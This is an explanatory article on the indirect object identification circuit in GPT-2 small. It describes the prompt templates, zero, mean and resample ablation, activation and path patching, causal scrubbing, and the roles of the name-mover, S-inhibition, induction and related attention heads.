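# The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small: a landmark of interpretability research outside the frontier developers

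## What is the indirect object identification task, and what kind of model is GPT-2 small?

The indirect object identification circuit is a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Attention heads are the parts of the model that carry information from one word to another. Together, these 26 complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an organisation that builds no frontier models, published this explanation in *Interpretability in the Wild* in November 2022.

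The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithm that a trained network's parameters implement. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They studied toy models with at most two layers. Wang and colleagues wanted the same kind of account of a behaviour that a full language model had learned from ordinary text.

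### The task and its prompts

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the first part of each prompt introduces two people. The second part repeats one of them as the subject and stops just before the name of the other, the indirect object. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In every prompt, the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. Four positions in the prompt have labels: IO is the indirect object's name (Mary), S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject's name (John), and END is the last position ("to"), where the model predicts what comes next.

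Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. One of them is "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where A is the indirect object and B the subject. A program filled the slots at random from 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for the places and objects, so some of the sentences are odd. The templates are close variations on one another, though two of them involve no gift (the pair have a long argument and then B "said to" A). The often-quoted Mary and John sentence doesn't exactly match any of the templates, since the nearest one starts with "After" and not "When".

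In the template above, the names come in the order B, A, B, A. The team also used every template with the first two names swapped, which gives the order A, B, B, A. Researchers call these versions BABA and ABBA. A model could answer every ABBA prompt correctly by copying the first name in the sentence, so the answers to those prompts alone wouldn't show whether it was using a more sophisticated rule.

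Another set of prompts, the ABC prompts, serves as a comparison. They use the same templates but put a different name in each of the three slots, so no name occurs twice and the sentence has no single right recipient. Because the grammar stays the same, any difference in the model's internal values between an IOI prompt and its ABC counterpart must come from the names or the repetition.

| Type | Example | Right completion |
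|---|---|---|
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| ABC | When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to | none in particular |

### The parts of the model

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It is small, with about 124 million parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A common name such as "Mary" is one token, while a rare name may take several. The team used only single-token names, places and objects so that S2, for example, falls at the same position in every prompt from a given template.

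At each position, the model starts from a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads the current vector and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network). The MLP processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions. The search for the circuit concentrated on heads because the model has to produce "Mary" at END, and some head or chain of heads has to move the name there from about ten tokens earlier.

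GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. Each head is labeled by its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The circuit contains 26 heads, which is 18% of the total. Wang and colleagues give a much smaller figure, 1.1%, because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and the circuit includes each head only at the positions where it contributes to the task.

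A single head works in two steps, the first of which determines which positions it reads from. At every position, the head computes two short vectors from the residual stream, a query and a key. The dot product of the query at END with the key at IO gives a score for how much END should draw on IO. The softmax function then converts the scores for all positions up to and including END into weights that add up to 1. Later positions are excluded because the model predicts text from left to right. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights.

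In the second half, the head computes a third vector, the value, at each position and averages the values according to the weights. It converts the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the residual stream at END. Suppose a head at END puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.1 on each "John". It then adds mostly information from the position of "Mary", with a little from the two positions of "John".

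A head therefore has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. They only ever act in pairs, so two products describe the head completely. The QK matrix combines the query and key weights and determines where the head reads from. The OV matrix combines the value and output weights and determines what the head writes once it has read. If x_j is the residual stream at position j and a_j the weight on that position, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

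```
score(END, j)  =  x_END · W_QK · x_j
output at END  =  sum over all j of  a_j · W_OV · x_j
```

Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it writes. One head could attend to names and copy them, and another could attend to the same names and write something that makes them less likely. The separation also lets a researcher feed the vector for "Mary" straight through a head's OV matrix and examine the output, whether or not the head would have attended to "Mary" in a real sentence.

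### Scoring the model

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at END into logits, which are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues' main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. If "Mary" gets 14 and "John" gets 11, the logit difference is 3. Since softmax is exponential, that makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John" (e³ ≈ 20). If the difference is negative, the wrong name is more probable.

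The logit difference suits this kind of research because one can estimate how much of the 3 points comes from each head. Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream, and the step from the stream to the logits is close to linear.

Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model scored the indirect object higher than the subject 99.3% of the time and gave it a mean probability of 49%.

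The 99.3% is less impressive than it sounds because it only compares two names, ignoring the other 50,000 or so tokens, and random guessing would score 50%. If "the" had a logit of 15 in the earlier example, where the names had logits of 14 and 11, the difference would still be 3 and the prompt would still count as a success, even though the model's top prediction would be "the". The 49% figure also means that about half of the probability goes to something other than the right name, and very little of that half can be going to the subject.

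Other researchers have measured the gap. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) used prompts of a similar design. The model scored the right name above the other name in about 99% of cases, but its accuracy was only about 91%, because a third token can outscore both names. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let GPT-2 small write its own continuation, and it produced the right name on 79.7% of 300 prompts. Across five random draws of prompts, the figure ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%. In the first draw, the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody hands over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255, possibly because "gave the keys to" reads like the start of "the keys to the house", so that "the" outranks any name. These prompts differ somewhat from the original ones, so the percentages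 are not strictly comparable, but they show that the model completes the task less often than a comparison of the two names alone would suggest.

The circuit therefore explains how the model ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why it expects a name after "to", since the logit difference does not measure that expectation.

Even so, researchers still use the two-name test. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in the field's literature. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) still use 15 templates in both name orders, with ABC prompts for reference and only the two names as possible answers. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) uses its own twelve templates but the same criterion for a correct answer.

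### The proposed algorithm, and why the team chose this task

Wang and colleagues propose that the model's procedure amounts to three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The three-step procedure only counts names, without identifying subjects, objects or acts of giving, so it would have nothing to output if a sentence mentioned Mary twice as well. It is still only a hypothesis about how the model does the task. The three steps are enough, but so is "find the subject of the last clause and name the other person", which gives identical answers on all 15 templates. The model's answers to those prompts can't distinguish between the two procedures, which is why researchers need to look inside the model.

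A large part of IOI's appeal was that it gave researchers a short rule to test. In *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, a public request for more tasks of this kind, Redwood asked for behaviours that appear in ordinary training text, follow a simple rule, and are ones GPT-2 small can already manage. It gave the rule for IOI as "fill in the name that appeared only once so far". The model only had to give the expected answer a high enough probability, not rank it first. Redwood rated two other tasks above IOI, which were completing acronyms (such as "Big Government Agency (" with "BGA") and simply repeating an earlier sequence. One drawback of IOI was that it is harder to identify exactly which sentences in the training text are examples of it.

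The team reasoned that a task with discrete steps is more likely to be carried out by discrete parts of the network, whereas a looser skill, such as predicting which words tend to follow others, might be spread across all of it. A program can also generate thousands of prompts for a well-defined task and alter them one name at a time. A toy model would have been even easier to study, but the team wanted evidence on whether this kind of analysis could work on real language models.

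The researchers called this way of choosing tasks "streetlight interpretability", after the old joke about the drunk who looks for his wallet under the lamp post because the light is better there. They accepted that it selects for behaviours that are easy to interpret, and that IOI is probably unrepresentative of what a model does in general. A success can therefore show that at least one natural behaviour of a real language model can be analysed this way, but not how many others can. When the work came out, Neel Nanda said in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* that it was perhaps the third well-understood circuit in any real model, so there were few cases from which to estimate that number.

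## How do ablation and path patching find the heads responsible?

To find out which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads put "Mary" above "John", Wang and colleagues relied mainly on interventions. They changed the output of one component while the model was running and checked whether the logit difference moved. Where a head attends is only a clue, because a head can attend to "Mary" and still write something that no later part of the model uses. What an intervention shows depends heavily on what replaces the original output.

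### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The simplest form of ablation, zero ablation, replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, so that the head adds nothing to the residual stream. This also removes anything the head writes on every prompt regardless of the names. Later layers were trained with that constant contribution, so removing it may disrupt them even if the head carried no information about who is who. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and they considered zero an arbitrary value.

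Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which keeps what is the same across those prompts and averages out what varies. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's actual output on another prompt, which also keeps the constant part but takes the varying part from that other prompt.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose one component of a head's output is 4 on every prompt and means "a name comes next". Another component is +3 when the right name is Mary and −3 when it is John, and the reference prompts contain equal numbers of each. On a prompt where the answer is Mary, the head's output would become:

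| Replacement | "A name comes next" | Mary (+) or John (−) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | +3 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | 4 | +3 or −3, depending on the other prompt |

In this example the head never produces a 0 in the last column, so even mean ablation gives the later layers an input they never receive in normal operation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which proposes a general method for testing explanations of a network, raises this objection among others. It recommends resampling because the replacement values then have the same distribution as the real ones and lose only their connection to the current prompt.

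The correct replacement depends on the researcher's purpose. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the type of ablation partly defines the task under study. Zero ablation is the right choice if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, because mean ablation leaves that mechanism intact. Mean ablation suits the narrower question that Wang and colleagues chose, which is how the model selects between two names once it is going to output one.

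### Which prompts to average over

In early versions of the work, the researchers mistakenly used the IOI prompts themselves as reference prompts when averaging each head's output. Some heads in the proposed circuit detect that a name has occurred before. Ablating them seemed to do almost no harm, which made little sense if the model worked by detecting the repeated name.

Every IOI prompt repeats a name. Averaging a head's output over many of these prompts obscures which name was repeated but preserves the fact that one was. The "ablated" heads were therefore still passing on part of the information that the ablation was supposed to remove.

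The ABC prompts solve this problem because they repeat no name. A head's average output over them therefore contains no information about which name is repeated or whether any name is. It still contains whatever the head normally contributes to processing a sentence of that form, which the team wanted to keep.

For the same reason, the researchers took a separate average for each template. They ablated heads at particular token positions, and the same position can have different grammatical roles in different templates. The fifth token is a name in "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]" (the comma counts as a token), but it is the verb "went" in "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]". Averaging across both would mix the two roles and destroy grammatical information unrelated to the task. According to Miller and colleagues, each average came from only about seven ABC prompts, which is a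 small sample for cancelling out the effects of particular names.

### Activation patching

The team found the circuit mainly with forms of activation patching. This is the same operation as resample ablation, except that the researcher deliberately picks the other prompt to control which facts change. They used mean ablation mostly to test the finished circuit, by knocking out everything outside it and checking whether the circuit could still do the task.

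Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the basic procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers run the model on a source prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a second prompt, overwrite one activation with the saved value, and see how the output changes. They repeat this for every component of interest.

The experiment can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways of altering an IOI sentence. Applied to the pattern "Mary and John … John", four of them are:

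| Altered names | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name and its place in the sentence |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name, but not its place |
| Mary and John … Anna | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Anna and Paul … Tom | All the names, and whether any occurs twice |

The direction of the patch can also change the result. Inserting activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original sentence ("noising") shows which components the model needs to keep giving the right answer. Inserting activations from the original sentence into a run on the altered prompt ("denoising") shows which components are enough to restore the right answer. If either of two heads can do a job alone, noising one of them has no effect because the other still works, whereas denoising either one restores the behaviour. If the job needs both heads, noising either one breaks the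 behaviour, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tried to recover the IOI circuit with ordinary patching of this kind. They replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and then restored the original output of one head at a time. To score each head, they expressed the recovery as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

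```
effect = (LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_original − LD_altered)
```

Here LD is the logit difference between the name that is correct for the original prompt and the other name. If it is 3 on the original prompt, −3 on the altered prompt and 0 after the patch, the head has an effect of 0.5. Over 500 prompts, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. Every head they detected belonged to the published circuit, but they found only one of the three heads that contribute most to copying the correct name to the output. The strict threshold may explain some of the misses. They concluded that finding the whole circuit takes both path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

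### Direct and indirect effects

Ordinary patching doesn't show how a head produces its effect. For example, head 8.6 is part of the circuit and acts at END. Changing its output there changes the residual stream that every later layer reads at END. This could affect the logits directly, or it could alter the query of head 9.9, so that 9.9 attends to and copies a different name. It could also affect other heads in layers 9, 10 and 11, some of which make the right answer less likely.

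All of this ends up in a single number. Suppose that patching 8.6 costs 1.5 points of logit difference through the heads that copy names, but also weakens the heads that push the other way, which gives back 0.5. Ordinary patching would report a loss of 1 point and nothing about the two opposing routes. (These figures are invented.)

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a more general version of the problem. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads from A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same results in both cases. To tell them apart, one has to change what A sends to one destination while keeping what it sends everywhere else the same.

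### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. It needs a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the residual stream after the last layer, from which the model computes the logits. The procedure runs the model four times, using an IOI prompt and its ABC counterpart.

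1. Run the model on the ABC prompt and record all activations.
2. Run it on the IOI prompt and record all activations.
3. Run it on the IOI prompt again with every head frozen at its output from step 2, except for the sender, which gets its output from step 1. Recompute the MLPs and the layer norms (steps that rescale the residual stream before a component reads it). Record the value that the receiver would now take.
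4. Run it on the IOI prompt once more with no heads frozen. Insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it run normally, and read off the logit difference.

The freezing in step 3 isolates the path. A change in the sender would normally alter the heads in between, and those would alter the receiver. Fixing the outputs of those heads blocks this route. In step 4 the sender is back to normal, so the only change made to the model is in what the receiver got from the sender.

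The team compared the logit difference from the last run with the model's ordinary logit difference and averaged the change over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A large drop means the connection helps the model favor the right name, while a rise means it hinders this.

Because step 3 recomputes the MLPs, a signal that goes from the sender through an MLP to the receiver also counts as "direct". This fits the team's decision to study attention heads, but an MLP could play an important part in what appears in the results as a plain link between two heads.

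### Two examples

This example uses the opening sentence about Mary and John and its ABC counterpart about Anna, Paul and Tom. The first sender is head 9.9 at END, and the receiver is the final residual stream at END.

The first two runs record the output of head 9.9 at END for each sentence. The third repeats the run about Mary and John, but replaces 9.9's output with the one recorded for Anna, Paul and Tom. The procedure holds the heads in layers 10 and 11 at their original outputs, so they can't respond to the change, but it recomputes the MLPs in layers 9 to 11, so these do respond. The final residual stream loses what 9.9 wrote about Mary and is otherwise almost unchanged. Only the last layer norm and the conversion to logits come after this receiver, so the fourth run has little left to compute. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 2, say, then 9.9 was directly responsible for about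 1 point.

In one example, the sender is head 8.6 at END and the receiver is the query of head 9.9 at END. In the third run, the researcher replaces 8.6's output with its output for the ABC sentence. The layer 8 MLP is the only MLP recomputed between the two heads. Head 9.9 then computes its query from a residual stream in which 8.6's contribution comes from the ABC sentence, and the researcher saves that query.

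In the final run, 8.6 runs normally and 9.9 gets the saved query. Its keys and values still come from the original sentence, so the new query changes only how much 9.9 attends to each word. If 8.6 had been steering it away from "John", 9.9 will now attend more to "John" and less to "Mary", and it will copy a different mixture to the output. The layers after 9.9 run as usual, so the drop in logit difference measures how much the model depends on what 8.6 contributes to that query, whether 9.9 then affects the output directly or through later layers.

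In this experiment, the team patched the queries of 9.9 and two similar heads together. This is more efficient than testing each pair, but it measures the effect on the group, so it doesn't establish how strongly 8.6 affects 9.9 in particular.

### Searching backward from the logits

The researchers found it easiest to start at the output and work towards the input. They first tested the path from every head at END to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference, and 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. The researchers then looked for the earlier heads that these depended on, and repeated this step back through the model.

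At each stage, path patching identified connections but not the information they carried. The team had to work that out separately by looking at attention patterns and designing experiments for each group of heads. For the name-copying heads, for example, they checked whether the OV matrix turned a name into a higher score for that same name.

The researchers also had to decide which inputs to follow. A head depends on earlier heads through its queries, keys and values, so the number of possible routes grows quickly. For the name-copying heads, they followed only the queries. They reasoned that the values just carry the names to be copied, and that the key at "Mary" probably contains little about the task because "Mary" comes before the second "John", which determines which name is repeated. This reasoning is sensible, but a search that relies on untested arguments can miss parts of the circuit.

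The team next tested all three inputs to the heads that steer the name-copying heads' queries. The values mattered most, the keys had some influence, and the queries had no significant direct effect. This led the team to several heads acting at S2, the second "John". Path patching the keys of some of those heads then led to heads in the early layers that act at the token after the first "John".

Because the procedure puts ABC activations into an IOI run, it is a form of noising and has the weakness that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. A head that can replace another's function but is inactive while the other is working will show little effect in the intact model. GPT-2 small has such heads, and the team found them only after knocking out the main name-copying heads and repeating the search.

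### Where the method came from

Wang and colleagues present path patching as a generalisation of earlier work in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces an effect. In the standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug then affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

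Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators and used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2 models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it has for "man". They called the resulting change in the ratio the natural indirect effect. To measure the natural direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

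The indirect-effect experiment is essentially activation patching under another name. It suits a neural network better than a medical trial because a researcher can run the same sentence under both conditions, while no patient can both take a drug and not take it. On one set of test sentences, intervening on just 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

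Path patching separates the routes that lead onward from a mediator, which Vig and colleagues did not do. Vig and colleagues also use "direct effect" to mean everything that bypasses the chosen component, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to mean that component's own influence when no other attention head passes it on.

### A formal version, and causal scrubbing

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and other researchers at Redwood extended the technique from links between heads to whole paths from input to output. As Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it, one rewrites the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a small network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to a running total, this gives:

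```
original:           f1( f0(x)  + x  ) + f0(x)  + x
one copy per path:  f1( f0(x3) + x2 ) + f0(x1) + x0
```

If all four copies are the same, the two lines give the same answer. To test the claim that f1 doesn't use what f0 writes, a researcher replaces x3 with a different input and leaves the other copies unchanged. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. A more complex hypothesis lists the paths that matter, and the test replaces the input to all the other paths. The average change in the output, relative to the change from replacing the whole input, measures how much the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

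Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on a well-known account of how a two-layer model continues a sequence it has seen before. The simplest version of the account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect, which rose to 73.5% after several rounds of adding paths. A plausible account of a few heads can be broadly right and still leave out most of what they do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also point out that even a perfect score doesn't show that a hypothesis is complete. If several components settled the output by majority vote, a hypothesis that listed only a bare majority of them would pass perfectly.

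Path patching has been described as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Both methods start with a hypothesis about how the model works and replace the activations that should not matter if it is true. Causal scrubbing also tests claims about what the important activations represent. In an example from Redwood Research, the hypothesis is that a component registers only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. If so, its output for an input that begins with 5 should be interchangeable with its output for one that begins with 8. The algorithm makes as many such swaps as the hypothesis allows and measures how much the model's performance suffers.

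Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than asking which heads matter, since it can fail when a researcher has found the right heads but misunderstood what they do. By the time the IOI results came out, the team considered it a more robust way to validate a circuit than the mean ablations they had used. It is also harder to apply to a full model, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

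More recently, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, returned to whole paths with a search that needs less compute. They start at the logits, extend paths backward one step at a time, and drop any whose effect is too small. Applied to the IOI task, their method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the published circuit but only 47.6% of the connections between them. These figures don't measure how many components outside that circuit the method also flagged. They are good evidence that the original search found heads that matter, but weaker evidence that it identified the right connections.

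## How do the heads pick out the right name?

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven classes. In the sentence about Mary and John, heads in the early layers attend from the second "John" to the first, or to the word just after it, and add information about the repetition to the residual stream at the second "John". Heads in layers 7 and 8 move that information to END, where it changes the queries of three heads in layers 9 and 10. Those three then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction.

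In the table, S1+1 is the token after the first "John".

| Class | Heads | Act at | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Mark S1+1 as the token that follows "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | The same, by another route |
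| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Matter mostly when the name movers are knocked out |

These add up to 26, but some official listings of the work give 28. The higher number appears in the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted the work for 2023, and in the nearly identical abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. Most likely the ICLR page kept the workshop abstract after the team had revised its count. Neither abstract lists individual heads, so it isn't clear which two the team dropped.

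### Name movers and negative name movers

At END, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three that directly raise the logit difference, put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object's name. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name movers.

One piece of evidence is a correlation. Over 500 samples, the more weight a name mover put on a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). The team also wanted to know whether the heads copy names in general, so they fed names straight through each head's OV matrix and ignored its attention. They called the result the copy score and computed it like this:

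1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. This gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Apply the final layer norm and the matrix that produces logits, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether the original name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass the check. All three name movers score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%. A head would rarely put the right name among its top five of about 50,000 tokens by chance, so the high scores are strong evidence of copying.

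The name movers' OV matrices copy "John" just as well as "Mary", so the copying step doesn't favor the right name. The choice between the two names has to come from where the heads attend.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend from END to the indirect object's name, but they make the name they attend to less likely. The team measured this by computing the copy score with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, which shows roughly how often the name is among the five tokens the head lowers most. These negative name movers score 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

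Two of the heads work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge. Training penalizes a model heavily for giving the actual next word a very low probability, so the model may benefit from being less confident in a name it has copied. The team didn't test this explanation, and later researchers traced the behavior to a more general mechanism called copy suppression.

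Both classes also act on tokens that aren't names. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, most of the name movers raise the score of the token that comes next in the repetition, and the negative name movers lower it.

### S-inhibition heads

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary", the team patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When the team patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads normally reduce attention to the subject's first occurrence (S1), so the team called them S-inhibition heads.

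From END, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.51 on the second "John". The information they pick up there could steer the name movers in two ways. What Wang and colleagues call the token signal would identify the name, so that the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it appears. The position signal would identify the place where "John" first appeared, so that the name movers attend less to that place whatever name is in it.

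In an ordinary IOI prompt, the two signals always agree. To separate them, the team used activation patching, replacing the output of all four S-inhibition heads on the original sentence with their output on altered versions of it.

If the original sentence is "Mary and John … John" and the altered one is "John and Mary … John", the repeated name is "John" in both, so the token signal is still correct for the original. But the first "John" in the altered sentence stands where "Mary" stands in the original, so the position signal steers the name movers away from "Mary". The team inverted the token signal by making "Mary" the repeated name, or made it irrelevant by using unrelated names.

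There are six combinations, including the unaltered one. The right answer is always "Mary" because the model completes the same sentence each time. The last two columns show the measured logit difference beside the value given by a formula explained below.

| S-inhibition output taken from | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Formula | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 |
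| Anna and Paul … Paul | original | unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| John and Mary … Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| John and Mary … John | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 |
| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 |

Inverting the token signal alone lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and the model still prefers "Mary". Inverting the position signal alone lowers it to −0.99, so the model prefers "John". When both are inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary", and the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it.

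Wang and colleagues summarize the results with a formula that adds the two effects:

```
logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token
```

Each variable is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and the token variable is 0 when the names are unrelated. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal. For the fourth row, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, compared with a measured −0.99.

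The average gap over the six rows is 0.28, or about 8% of the baseline, which is close to the 7% error the team reports. But all six measured values are higher than the formula's, which would be unlikely if the errors were random. Adding a constant 0.28 to the formula would reduce the average gap to 0.10, or about 3%. The measured values are possibly higher because the experiment changed only the four S-inhibition heads. Other parts of the model were still processing the original sentence and may slightly favor "Mary" by some other route.

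The sum describes the data well, but it shows that the algorithm differs from the three-step procedure, which drops a name because it occurs twice. In the model, a pointer to a place in the sentence has the stronger influence. The team considered this one of the more interesting findings because the heads pass on the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself.

### Where the position signal comes from

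The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" while attending to the second, so an earlier head must already have written that position at the second "John". When the team patched the paths to the S-inhibition heads' values, four heads at the second "John" had a significant effect.

Two of these heads, 0.1 and 3.0, are duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token after the first "John", which is typical of induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads in toy models, where they continue earlier patterns. If a text contains "John went" and later "John", an induction head raises the score of "went".

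An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, because the word "went" doesn't itself indicate that "John" came before it. The earlier head, called a previous token head, attends from "went" to "John" and writes information about "John" at "went". At the second "John", the induction head can then attend to a position whose previous token was "John". Wang and colleagues searched for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at S1+1 and found two, 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the previous token.

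To check that these roles weren't specific to IOI prompts, the team drew 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary, repeated the sequence once, and measured where every head in the model attended. Such text has repetition but no names or grammar.

Of all 144 heads, 2.2 and 4.11 attended most, on average, to the preceding token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attention to a token's earlier occurrence, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attention to the token after that earlier occurrence. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token, so they both attend and copy as induction heads should.

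The evidence for the remaining three heads at S2 is weaker. Wang and colleagues found heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 when they examined the S-inhibition heads' keys, and they call them "fuzzy" because their attention is spread out. Head 5.8 puts a weight of less than 0.1 on S1+1, and 5.9 also attends to tokens before the subject's name. Head 0.10 did not stand out in the random-token test. In ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a name that has occurred before, it attends to the earlier occurrence. The team hypothesizes that these three heads amplify the position signal.

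The researchers also replaced the output of the early heads (the duplicate token and induction heads) with their output on sentences where the position signal was different. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. When the replacement came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% as large. So the early heads supply nearly all of the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may get the token signal by reading the name "John" directly from the second "John", where they already attend.

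For lack of time, Wang and colleagues did not check whether the duplicate token heads' QK matrices compare tokens for a match, or whether their OV matrices copy information about position. Induction heads normally help predict the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, which here would be "went". In this circuit, their output instead helps the S-inhibition heads locate "John", and the team did not work out how.

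### What the position signal encodes

The team expected the position signal to encode the distance between the first and second "John". Taking the S-inhibition output from sentences with a longer opening, which moves every name but keeps that distance the same, barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56). This rules out absolute position but does not establish that the signal encodes distance. All 15 templates join the two names with "and", so swapping the names changes both the distance to the second "John" and which side of "and" the first "John" is on.

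Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the deciding factor is which side of "and" a name is on. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will have one recognizable meaning.

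Kissane and colleagues rewrote the output of the layer 5 attention heads in this way and set one feature at a time to zero. Removing any one of three features noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on tokens that had occurred earlier in the text just before or just after "and".

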